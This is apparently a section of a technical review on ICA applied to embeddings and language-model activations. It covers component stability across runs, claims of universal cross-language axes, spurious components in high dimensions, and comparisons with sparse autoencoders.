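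Two runs can also find different components, because they reach different local maxima, stop too early or rotate nearly Gaussian directions differently. In the last case, one run might return components a and b, and the other (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each component then has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both components from the other run. If 100 directions are free to rotate, a component's best match will typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.27.

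### Clustering ten runs

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, measured how many components of word embeddings are repeatable. They used Icasso, a procedure that Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito developed for brain imaging in 2004. Their data were 300-dimensional fastText vectors for 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese.

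For each language, the team ran ICA ten times, which gave 3,000 components. Icasso starts with each component in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, here until 300 remained. Similarity is the absolute value of the correlation. Each cluster C then gets a quality index:

index = average similarity within C − average similarity between C and all other components.

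The index is 1 if all ten runs find exactly the same component and it is uncorrelated with the other components. In a cluster of ten, an index of 0.8 requires an average correlation of about 0.8 between different members.

The index fell sharply below 0.8, so Li and colleagues used that value as the limit for a stable component:

| Language | Stable clusters | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 39% |
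| Chinese | 104 | 35% |
| Japanese | 64 | 21% |

By this standard, most components in each language were not reliably repeatable, so someone who labels all 300 components from a single run is probably labelling many that would not appear in another. Some components may have been unstable only because the algorithm had not converged, which can take thousands of iterations on word embeddings.

The count of stable clusters also depends on how the formula averages similarity within a cluster, because the average includes each component's similarity to itself, which is 1. A component that appeared in only one run and resembled nothing else would get an index close to 1. Judging whether a cluster is stable therefore requires its size as well as its index, and Li and colleagues give only the index.

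They suggest that Chinese had more stable clusters than Japanese because Chinese words have more meanings each, judging by the number of English words a dictionary lists for them, but they did not test this. Heavier tails don't explain the difference. In the fastText vectors that Yamagiwa and colleagues analysed, the median excess kurtosis of the components was 21 for Japanese and 12 for Chinese, which should make the Japanese components easier to find.

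All ten runs used the same words, so the test measures only the effect of the random start. It does not show whether the same components would return with a different sample of words or with embeddings retrained on the same text.

### Repeat runs on sentence embeddings

Myntti and colleagues ran a similar check in 2026 on the component that best separates English sentences from their translations. They fitted 32 components eight times for each combination of four embedding models and ten languages. This component was the same across runs for all ten languages in both LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large, nine in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and seven in bge-m3, or 36 of the 40 cases. For Ukrainian in bge-m3, six runs gave one component and two gave another.

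This is better than the result for word embeddings, but the test was easier. The team chose models and data in which one component clearly stood out, and focused on that component instead of all 32. The similarity measure may also have overstated the match, because it compares rows of the unmixing matrix instead of scores. In the small example from the section on PCA, the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) compute two uncorrelated sources, yet their cosine is −0.95.

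The Gini coefficient, the team's summary measure, varied by about 1% or less between runs in every case, even when different components stood out in different runs. A stable coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the component behind it is the same.

### Matching axes across seven languages

In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues made the best-known claim about ICA and embeddings, that the axes ICA finds "appear to be nearly universal, regardless of the language". They had fitted ICA separately to fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese.

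The team used dictionaries to compare axes across languages. For English and Spanish, it had 11,965 translation pairs covering 4,991 English words. It used the scores of each English word and its translation to correlate every English axis with every Spanish one, which gave 90,000 correlations. It then matched the axes greedily, pairing the two with the highest correlation, setting them aside, and repeating with the rest. After doing this for all six other languages, it sorted the English axes by their average correlation with their partners.

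The five best-matched axes were about first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Among the first 100 axes of English and Spanish, the correlations between matched axes were clearly positive, and those between most other pairs were close to zero. PCA axes matched much less well under the same procedure.

Greedy matching can miss the best overall assignment. Suppose English axis 1 correlates at 0.6 and 0.55 with two Spanish axes, and English axis 2 correlates at 0.55 and 0.1 with the same two. Greedy matching picks the pair at 0.6, which leaves the pair at 0.1, although the other assignment would give two pairs at 0.55. Greedy matching also pairs every axis, even when the correlation is weak. The paper's heat maps show only the best 100 of the 300 axes, though its appendix also plots the correlations of the matched axes.

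Chance is unlikely to explain the strongest matches. With about 5,000 words and roughly Gaussian scores, the highest of 90,000 correlations between unrelated axes would be about 0.06. Heavy tails would raise this figure, but hardly enough to produce 100 clear matches. PCA also serves as a control, since greedy matching could have inflated its correlations in the same way.

Researchers already knew that word embeddings in different languages have similar shapes, which makes PCA's failure to find matching axes informative. If two clouds of points had exactly the same shape, PCA would find matching axes too, provided that no two eigenvalues were equal. But when neighbouring eigenvalues are close, a small difference between the clouds can rotate the principal axes a lot. Directions with heavy tails seem to change less under such differences.

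### How many axes pass a statistical test

Li and colleagues replaced greedy matching with a significance test that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar had published in 2013 for comparing brain components between people. The null hypothesis is that a component in one language is independent of a component in another. The test corrects for multiple comparisons, and the team set its error rates at 1%. To link the languages, they used 6,903 words with translations in all three.

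For each language, the team took the 118 clusters with the highest quality index and used the component at the centre of each. These included 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese clusters that scored below the team's own limit of 0.8. Of the 354 components, 120 (34%) had a counterpart in at least one other language. They formed 47 groups, of which 26 covered all three languages, 10 covered Japanese and Chinese, 7 covered English and Japanese, and 4 covered English and Chinese.

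In one of these groups, the English words were "boat", "sail" and "buoy", the Japanese words meant "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling", and the Chinese words meant "fisherman", "sampan" and "whaling". Other groups were about religion, film, mathematics and the army.

The 26 groups shared by all three languages amount to 22% of the 118 axes tested in each language and 9% of the original 300. Most of the tested axes had no significant counterpart, though Li and colleagues regard their results as strengthening the idea of universal axes.

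A significant match can be weak. A correlation of 0.147 was enough to start a group, and 0.111 was enough to join one. At 0.147, one component accounts for only about 2% of the variance of the other. Such a correlation makes it implausible that the two components are independent, but it doesn't show that they have the same meaning.

Five people who knew all three languages therefore judged whether the words in each group belonged together. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.364, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues take this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement. But kappa measures how much the judges agreed with one another, and they could have agreed that a group made no sense. The figures behind the kappa imply that the judges accepted either 62% or 38% of the groups on average, but don't show which.

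### Translation as a test

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether they could use the matched axes to translate English words into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. For each of 1,500 English words, a program reordered the axes, found the nearest of 50,000 words in the other language, and counted a success if that word was a correct translation.

For comparison, the team trained two maps on known translations. Least squares can use any linear map, with 90,000 free numbers, while the Procrustes method allows only a rotation, possibly with reflections. The team ran everything on separately trained fastText vectors and on MUSE vectors, which other researchers had already aligned across languages. It then repeated the test after distorting each language's vectors at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

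| Method | Separately trained | Same, distorted | Pre-aligned | Same, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Procrustes | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

On separately trained vectors, ICA translated about one word in five correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 27% for Spanish to 11% for Russian. This was about 20 times PCA's accuracy, while guessing would be right 0.002% of the time and the trained maps reached 85%.

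Translation accuracy can be low even when many axes match well. The cosine between a word's scores and its translation's is, on average, roughly the mean correlation of the 300 pairs of axes. Suppose that 100 pairs match well, with a correlation of 0.6, and the other 200 have a correlation of only 0.1. The average cosine would then be about 0.27. Among 50,000 unrelated words, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.25 by chance, and words with related meanings would be closer still, so the correct translation would often not be the closest word.

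ICA is fitted without supervision, but the team acknowledges that matching the axes across languages uses known translations, as the trained maps do. The team can't yet match them without a dictionary, but suggests that comparing the shapes of the score distributions might make this possible.

The evidence therefore supports a shared core of axes for subjects such as names, ships and food. But "nearly universal" is too strong a description of all 300 axes, given the 19.5% accuracy and the share that passed Li and colleagues' test.

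### Why distortion hardly affects ICA

To distort the vectors, the team multiplied each language's X by its own random matrix, built from two matrices of Gaussian numbers with a random rescaling between them. Square Gaussian matrices like these stretch some directions by a factor of almost 2 and shrink others almost to nothing, so the distortion was severe, although the team describes them as roughly orthogonal.

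ICA can undo any invertible linear distortion. If B distorts each embedding x = Ms, the result is Bx = (BM)s. The sources are unchanged and only the mixing matrix is new, so the unmixing matrix becomes WB⁻¹ and the scores are

(WB⁻¹)(Bx) = Wx.

In the small example, the unmixing matrix is W = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], and the embedding (2, 1) has scores of 1 and 0. Tripling the first coordinate changes the embedding to (6, 1) and W to [[1/3, −1], [−1/3, 2]], but the scores are still 1 and 0.

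The stability of ICA in the table is thus a mathematical property of the method, not further evidence that languages share axes. The small changes probably come from new random starts and numerical error. For Spanish, accuracy fell from 27.2% to 22.7%, which gives some idea of how much results can vary between runs.

On distorted vectors, the performance of the Procrustes method fell to the level of ICA because a rotation can't undo stretching. Least squares can, but the search for the nearest word then takes place in a distorted space, where the cosines have changed. The paper concludes that ICA is comparable to supervised methods, but this is true only of Procrustes on distorted vectors. A fairer comparison would whiten both languages' embeddings before applying Procrustes. Whitening reduces the distortion to a rotation, which Procrustes can undo, so this method would be as resistant to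 distortion as ICA.

The invariance also casts doubt on the team's view that MUSE vectors gave better results because they had already been aligned. A linear alignment makes no difference to ICA, and the accuracy stayed at 43.3% after the distortion had destroyed any alignment. The better results more likely come from a difference in how the two collections' original vectors were trained.

### BERT and image models

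The same 2023 study compared English fastText vectors with 100,000 BERT token vectors, linking them through the words that both vocabularies contained. The team matched 300 pairs of axes, which left 468 of BERT's 768 axes unmatched. The best-matched axes were about first names, community, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers.

Unlike static vectors, BERT's contextual vectors can also be used to test whether an axis follows a word's meaning in context. On the axis for ships and the sea, "shore" scored high in two sentences about the coast and almost zero in a third, which contained the phrase "shore up". The axis separated the two meanings, at least in this example.

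The team also fitted ICA to embeddings from five image models, using 100 pictures from each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It compared the axes of one model, ViT-Base, with those of the other four, and found that 276 ICA axes of ViT-Base had a match in all four. PCA had 292 such axes, although the PCA axes matched less clearly.

This count is poor evidence of shared meaning, because greedy matching assigns partners until one model has no axes left. The smaller models have 368, 384 and 512 axes, and ViT-Base has 768. Random assignment would still give about 123 ViT-Base axes a partner in every model. The correlations are better evidence, and between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12 they were high for ICA and much less clear for PCA.

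Image axes matched word axes less closely. The team split category names into single words, so pictures labelled "king snake" counted as examples of both "king" and "snake". Some axes still matched well. Pictures of bottles and beer scored high on one image axis, and the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine" scored high on the matching fastText axis. ViT-Base was trained on images paired with text, so a match with word vectors is less surprising. The team notes that ResMLP and Swin Transformer also aligned well with fastText. However, such models are usually trained to predict ImageNet labels, so some of the agreement may come from the categories people chose for ImageNet.

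### Five language models and later evidence

In their 2024 paper on cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the comparison to GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. They computed 50,000 token vectors with each of the four contextual models, with at most ten per token, and matched the axes to those of GloVe through shared words. They report more than 100 axes with common meanings across all five models, but could see none with PCA.

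The evidence for this is mainly a heat map of the best 100 axes, and the paper gives no minimum correlation for calling an axis common. The choice of examples also favoured agreement. When a word had several vectors in a model, the team showed the one with the highest score on the matched axis, whereas in 2023 it had drawn BERT's examples at random. The four contextual models are also alike in that all have 12 layers and 110 to 160 million parameters, and all processed sentences from the same news corpus.

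Few studies have tried to go further. Li and colleagues tried to repeat their three-language analysis with BERT on a parallel corpus of TED talks, but ICA did not converge. They attribute this mainly to a lack of data. The 2026 study by Myntti and colleagues tests repeat runs within each model but does not match axes between models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the seven-language experiment.

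Research with other methods also finds modest shared structure. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares sentence embeddings from three BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French. The average correlation between pairs of languages was 0.115, relative to a baseline of untrained models. This supports the idea that models trained on different languages learn partly similar spaces, but it does not identify any shared axes.

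Liu and Han have released the ICA components they fitted to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. These components would allow a stricter test on larger and newer models than those studied in 2024. A researcher could repeat each fit from several random starts, keep only the components that recur, and match those between models through shared tokens. Choosing the matches on one half of the tokens and measuring their correlations on the other half would prevent greedy matching from inflating the results.

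## When the components are dependent or spurious

A component that appears in every run may not be an independent source. It may be closely related to other components, or it may reflect a chance pattern in the sample.

### Why meanings are not independent

Texts about surgery are often about hospitals too. Suppose that 2% of texts are about surgery, 4% are about hospitals and 1% are about both. If the two subjects were independent, only 0.08% of texts would be about both. The correlation between the two subjects is 0.34. ICA components are always uncorrelated, so no pair of components can match both subjects exactly.

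Symmetric decorrelation, the step that keeps FastICA's rows apart, would remove the correlation with the smallest change to the features. With each feature scaled to variance 1, it gives

surgery component = 1.05 × surgery − 0.18 × hospitals,
hospital component = 1.05 × hospitals − 0.18 × surgery.

A text about hospitals but not surgery now scores −1.03 on the surgery component, while a text about neither scores −0.11. The −1.03 only offsets the texts about both subjects and doesn't reflect anything in the text that is the opposite of surgery. ICA may divide this adjustment differently between the two components, but it has to make some adjustment.

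The theorem that ICA recovers the sources assumes they are independent, so it does not apply here, but ICA still returns components. Their scores are uncorrelated but still dependent. Half of the texts with a high score on the surgery component also have a high score on the hospital component, compared with 4% of all texts.

### Measuring the dependence that remains

Oyama and colleagues measured this leftover dependence in word embeddings with a higher-order correlation. For components i and j it is

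E(sᵢ²sⱼ²),

the average over all words of the product of the squared scores. Every component has variance 1, so for independent components the value is E(sᵢ²)E(sⱼ²) = 1. It rises above 1 if the same words tend to have large scores on both. In the surgery example it is 8.2, and the 1% of texts about both subjects supply three quarters of that. For two features that each occur in 1% of texts but never together, it is only 0.02.

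The team fitted 300 components to Skip-gram vectors for 253,854 words. These are some of the pairs it lists:

| Top words of one component | Top words of the other | Higher-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins, rna | acid, hydrogen, acids | 2.32 |
| blood, organs, liver | disorder, mental, disorders | 2.12 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | beer, beers, ale | 1.93 |
| blood, organs, liver | s, and, was | 1.00 |
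| dishes, sauce, fried | statesman, astronomer, philosopher | 0.99 |

The words that contribute most to a high value usually combine both meanings. For the first pair, they include "ribose", "deoxyribose" and "phosphodiester". The top six words account for only about 5% of the amount by which the value exceeds 1, so the association does not depend on just a few words.

To test whether components with high higher-order correlations have related meanings, the team showed GPT-4o mini the top five words of each of the 100 most skewed components. For each one, the model had to choose the more closely related of two other components, the one with the highest higher-order correlation to it and one from the lowest 30%. The model chose the highly correlated component in 69% of comparisons and the other in 27%. When the fifth most correlated component replaced the first, the gap narrowed to 56.5% against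 40.5%.

The measure does not distinguish the two ends of a component, because squaring removes the sign. A high value could mean that words about food are often about drink, or that words at the positive end of one component tend to be at the negative end of the other. One has to look at the words to tell which.

The scores of the component with "s", "and" and "was" at the top correlate strongly with word frequency. In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues found no pronounced frequency bias in the ICA components of their Skip-gram vectors. Their fit gave frequent words many more rows, which may explain the difference.

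To map the whole structure, Oyama and colleagues took the 150 most readable components, by an automatic intrusion score, and linked each pair with a strength equal to their higher-order correlation. The resulting 11,175 links were too many to draw, so the team kept only the maximum spanning tree, the 149 links that join all the components with the greatest total strength and no loops. One branch connects the components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships, and another connects those for software licences, Windows and processors. The component for Greece is linked to those for Roman emperors, gods and archaeology.

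A tree can branch, unlike the single line of Axis Tour, but if three components are all related to each other, it still drops at least one of the three links. It also connects every component to at least one other, even if its strongest link is weak.

The links are useful for merging components. The team built a tree of all 300 components, divided it into 20 clusters and averaged the components in each. The shortened vectors had a correlation of 0.23 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.17 for random clusters of the same components. With 100 clusters the difference was smaller, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.29.

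### Sparsity or independence

Brain imaging researchers have argued for years about what ICA finds when the components are dependent. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. ICA splits the recording into maps with one score per voxel, so voxels correspond to the texts in an embedding analysis. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that Infomax and FastICA work on such data because the maps are sparse (each involves few voxels), not because they are independent.

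Their simulations mixed two artificial maps of 100 by 100 voxels. Each map had a rectangle of active voxels, whose values were higher on average than those of the background. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the area, so the maps were independent when the overlap was exactly 3% of the area. When the active values were tightly grouped, both algorithms failed to separate the independent maps. They succeeded once the team moved the rectangles apart, although this made the maps dependent. With rectangles covering only 4% and 5% of the area, both algorithms worked whatever the overlap.

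The team also showed flashing checkerboard wedges to three people in a scanner. The algorithms separated the responses to two wedges about equally well whether or not their overlap made them independent. Separation usually improved when the analysis included more of the inactive brain, which makes each response sparser.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, traced the failures to the shape of the distributions. The medium and large rectangles had produced sources with two peaks and almost no excess kurtosis. The version of FastICA in the simulations used kurtosis as its contrast, so it had little to go on. The reply repeated the test with sources that were always independent, and added a case with very large rectangles and a more flexible algorithm, ICA-EBM, that makes fewer assumptions about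 the sources. The error runs from 0 to 1, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as good:

| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did best with the very large rectangles, which Calhoun and colleagues describe as the least sparse case because most voxels are active. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. If the active value is treated as zero, only a few background voxels differ much from zero, so the map is sparse.

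Calhoun and colleagues are right about why the algorithms failed. FastICA missed the medium and large rectangles for the same reason that a search based on kurtosis misses features found in 21% of texts. But their new simulations contain only independent sources, so they do not refute the other half of the 2009 result, that the algorithms can also separate dependent maps. Calhoun and colleagues accept this in their reply and call it well known.

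In text embeddings, "about cars" is a rare feature with a heavy-tailed distribution, so FastICA can often find it even if it is not independent of other features, such as "Italian". A readable component is therefore good evidence of a rare, strongly expressed feature, but poor evidence that the feature is independent of the others.

Daubechies and colleagues note that rare features are also close to independent almost automatically. Two features that each occur in 1% of texts are independent if they occur together in one text out of 10,000. If they never occur together, changing very few texts would make them independent. The surgery example is different because its overlap is more than ten times what would be expected under independence.

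### Non-Gaussian directions in pure noise

Some components may reflect only chance. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied Gaussian noise with n points in d dimensions as both numbers grow. If d/n shrinks to zero, the scores along every direction look Gaussian. If d/n approaches a positive constant, the scores along some directions look non-Gaussian. If d/n grows without bound, then for any distribution, the scores along some direction approximate it.

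The extreme case comes down to counting equations. To give n texts the scores y₁ to yₙ, a direction w and a constant c must satisfy

wᵀxᵢ + c = yᵢ

for every text. In n − 1 dimensions there are n equations and n unknowns, so noise almost always has a solution. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, apply this to scores that take one value for half the points and another value for the rest. The excess kurtosis is then −2, the lowest possible, along a direction that contains only noise and has a true excess kurtosis of 0. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a similar result for two directions at once: with at least n − 1 dimensions, some projection of the data reproduces any flat picture of n points, apart from stretching and shearing.

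Embeddings usually have more texts than dimensions, but the margin varies:

| Data | d/n | d²/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 words, 300 dimensions | 0.006 | 1.8 |
| 2,048 documents, 768 dimensions | 0.375 | 288 |
| 2,048 documents, reduced to 50 dimensions | 0.024 | 1.2 |

The word vectors are fairly safe by the first ratio, but the documents are not. Kurtosis also depends on the second ratio. As shown in the discussion of varimax, an axis pointing at one typical text adds d²/n to the average fourth power, although the average squared change in the scores is only about d/n. For the 768-dimensional documents, an axis that singles out one document of pure noise has an excess kurtosis of about 286.

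Auddy and Yuan (2023) prove in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* that maximising the kurtosis of a sample finds the true sources if n is far above d², and fails if n is far below it. Reducing the documents to 50 dimensions raises their ratio n/d² to about that of the word vectors, but risks discarding rare topics. Neither ratio is far below 1, and the theorem does not specify how large or small the ratio must be.

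Even if a misleading direction exists, an efficient algorithm may not find it. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) worked out which distributions a broad class of efficient algorithms, including many gradient methods, can extract from Gaussian noise. If one ignores the signs of the scores, their condition implies that, for large data sets, such an algorithm can move the scores away from a Gaussian by at most √(d/n) standard deviations, in root mean square. This limit is 0.08 for the word vectors, 0.61 for the full document embeddings and 0.16 for the reduced ones.

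### Controls

The most direct check is to run the same analysis on noise. A researcher can draw as many Gaussian vectors as there are texts, with the same covariance as the embeddings, and repeat every step, including dimensionality reduction. Doing this about 20 times gives a range for how non-Gaussian the most non-Gaussian components are by chance. Components of the actual embeddings that fall within that range need other evidence before anyone interprets them.

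Gaussian noise is a slightly too weak control, because the lengths of real embeddings often vary more. Suppose that the whitened vectors point in random directions, and that half of them have half the average squared length and the rest have one and a half times the average. In 300 dimensions, every axis then has an excess kurtosis of about 0.7, and every pair of axes has a higher-order correlation of about 1.24. A stricter control therefore keeps the length of each whitened vector and randomizes its direction. It would also show how much of the dependence that Oyama and colleagues measured could come from length alone.

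Another check is to fit the centring, whitening and rotation on half of the texts and compute the excess kurtosis of each component's scores on the other half. It falls to near zero if the direction fitted noise and stays high if the feature is real. The estimate is imprecise, however. Among 1,024 held-out documents, a feature with a true frequency of 1% typically has an excess kurtosis between 70 and 140.

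All copies of a text have to go in the same half of the split. If a collection contains the same press release 20 times, ICA can produce a component for it, which will pass the test because both halves contain copies. The same applies to word vectors when frequent words have several rows. Grozavescu and Girolami add that splitting the sample reveals a failed search but does not fix it. A better result requires more texts or fewer dimensions to search.

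Comparing ICA components with random rotations of the whitened data shows what the search adds to whitening. Liu and Han used random directions as a baseline for language-model activations, and their ICA components were substantially less Gaussian. Such a difference is not enough in general to show real structure, since a search through noise would also find directions less Gaussian than random ones. But they had a million activations and at most a few thousand dimensions, so d/n was tiny and chance could not have changed the overall shape of the scores much.

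For dependence between components, the matching control is to shuffle one component's scores among the words. This preserves each component's distribution and removes any relation between the two components. The control is useful because the higher-order correlation of rare features depends on very few texts. In a sample of 10,000 texts, two independent 1% features coincide in one text on average. In 37% of samples they never coincide, which gives a higher-order correlation near 0, and in 26% they coincide two or more times, which gives a value of about 2 or higher. With 253,854 words, they coincide about 25 times on average, and the value is usually within about 0.2 of 1.

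### Outliers

A few extreme texts can produce a component even when the sample is large. Row normalisation helps when their vectors are unusually long, but a text can also be extreme because its vector points in an unusual direction. A page of computer code in a collection of news might be extreme in this way.

Clipping limits how much a single document can raise the kurtosis. Grozavescu and Girolami analyse a version of kurtosis that replaces any score beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. For scores on the scale of a standard Gaussian, their threshold is √(8 log n), or 7.8 for 2,048 documents. A document with a score of 27.7, the square root of 768, then adds 1.8 to the average fourth power instead of 288. But clipping also suppresses rare subjects. A subject found in two of the 2,048 documents gives each of them a score of about 32, and clipping removes nearly all of its contribution.

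Auddy and Yuan use estimates of kurtosis that resist extreme values. In theory, these estimates can recover the sources from a number of texts proportional to d instead of d². But searching for the sources this way takes far too long in practice, and they show that a large class of fast algorithms needs roughly d² texts whatever estimate it uses.

The share of a component's fourth moment that comes from its top document is that document's score to the fourth power, divided by the sum of the fourth powers of all the documents' scores. For a subject found in 1% of 2,048 documents, each of the 20 or so documents supplies about 5%. If one document supplies 90%, the component describes that document. Refitting without it will show whether any other documents support the same direction.

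## ICA compared with sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

Standard ICA returns at most one component per dimension of the data, so at most 768 for GPT-2 Small activations. A language model may represent far more than 768 properties of a text. Sparse autoencoders, now the standard tool for finding interpretable directions in activations, can learn many more features than there are dimensions, but they take a lot of compute to train and reconstruct the activations only approximately.

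### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer. It learns to rebuild each activation x from a few active entries in a long list f:

f = ReLU(Vx + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of

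‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The squared distance penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The sum adds to the loss for every active feature, so most features stay at zero for any one token. Some newer SAEs instead fix the number of features that can be active at once.

V corresponds to ICA's unmixing matrix and D to its mixing matrix. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes an SAE as ICA with a noise model added. If x is Df plus Gaussian noise, and each entry of f is a positive source with an exponential density, then the negative log of the joint probability of x and f is the SAE's objective, up to scale and a constant. ICA has no noise term and a square D, so f = D⁻¹x and only D has to be estimated.

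Unlike ICA, an SAE also doesn't require its features to be uncorrelated. It can have one feature for surgery and another for hospitals, whereas ICA would have to subtract part of one from the other to remove the correlation.

### Why a model might need more features than dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Three features in a plane show how it can work. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

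(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose each feature is independently present in 1% of tokens. If only the first is present, x = (1, 0), and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so an SAE can recover three features from two numbers. If the first two are both present, the SAE gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. Because the features are rare, this interference affects only about 1% of the tokens that have any of them.

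ICA has only two axes here, and they must be at right angles because the cloud is already white apart from its scale. At most one axis can therefore match a feature. Kurtosis can't be used to choose that axis, because the excess kurtosis is 47.5 along every direction in the plane, half the 95 of a single feature. Skewness does peak along the three feature directions, but a rotation can still line up only one axis with any of them.

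*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single dimension can store two rare features in opposite directions. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An ICA component with different meanings at its two ends may be storing features this way. Interpreting the ends separately lets d components describe up to 2d features.

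High-dimensional spaces can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this. In 768 dimensions, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. But small interferences add up. ICA computes its scores with a single linear map. According to Shi and colleagues, if k features can be active at once, such a map needs nearly k² dimensions to read every combination, whereas methods that exploit sparsity need roughly k.

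None of this establishes how many features a particular model has. A larger dictionary doesn't show this either, because an SAE can split one of the model's features into several, and it can miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When the features varied widely in frequency, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

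ICA could return at most 100 axes on such data, about 3% of the 3,200 features, and even those would be hard to find. If all the features are equally common, each supplies only about 3% of the variance along its own direction, and the excess kurtosis there is only about twice that along a random direction.

### The first comparison, in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) included ICA as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the studies that made SAEs popular. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from five passages on which it was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score was the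 correlation between predicted and actual activations.

SAE features scored far higher on average than raw coordinates, random directions, PCA or ICA, especially in the early layers. ICA was the best of these baselines and did about as well as the SAE in layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE had almost no advantage over the baselines.

The SAE's larger number of features doesn't explain its lead, because SAEs with fewer features than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the lead came from the bias and ReLU, which let an SAE ignore small values that an ICA score includes, and report that it did not. The ICA fit may have been poor. Liu and Han point out that Cunningham's team used an ordinary FastICA program, the kind that often failed to converge on GPT-2 Small.

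When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 25 to 40. By contrast, a full set of d ICA components can exactly reconstruct the vectors it was fitted to.

### High kurtosis and short context

Liu and Han returned to the comparison in June 2026 because training SAEs for every layer takes so much computation and storage. Training the hundreds of SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han used their modified version of FastICA to fit each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

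ICA's reading directions had the highest excess kurtosis in all three models. Random directions were close to Gaussian, and the columns of D from public SAEs fell in between.

ICA's lead over the SAEs is unsurprising because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because it projects onto the columns of D, which are the decoder directions an SAE uses to reconstruct activations rather than the encoder directions it uses to compute its features, and because the projection omits the ReLU. In one of the SAE sizes that Korznikov and colleagues trained, 160 of 73,728 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on 0.2% of tokens. A binary feature that rare has an excess kurtosis of about 456. The more informative result is that SAE directions are clearly non-Gaussian even though SAEs aren't explicitly trained to find such directions.

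Some components also have more kurtosis than heavy superposition would allow. A component for the word "after" in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has an excess kurtosis of 298. If "after" supplied only 3% of the variance on this axis, as in the artificial data, it would have to occur only about three times per million tokens to produce that figure. The word is much more common than that, so it must supply most of the variance.

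Liu and Han then measured how much context each component needs. For every component, they took the tokens on which it was strongest, typically about 20, and ran the model again on shortened passages. They started with each token alone and added one preceding token at a time, up to a total of 11 tokens. They stopped when the component was again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign as before. The average length needed is the component's effective receptive field.

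In the three models, components with higher kurtosis need less context (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). The "after" component needs only the word itself. A Gemma component for changes that follow an expression of time needs six tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of only 1.2.

Frequency may explain part of this relation. A topic can influence every token in a long passage, while a word affects only the places where it occurs. A yes-or-no feature present on 5% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 15, compared with 328 for one present on 0.3%. Scores for a topic may also rise and fall gradually, which would lower the kurtosis further.

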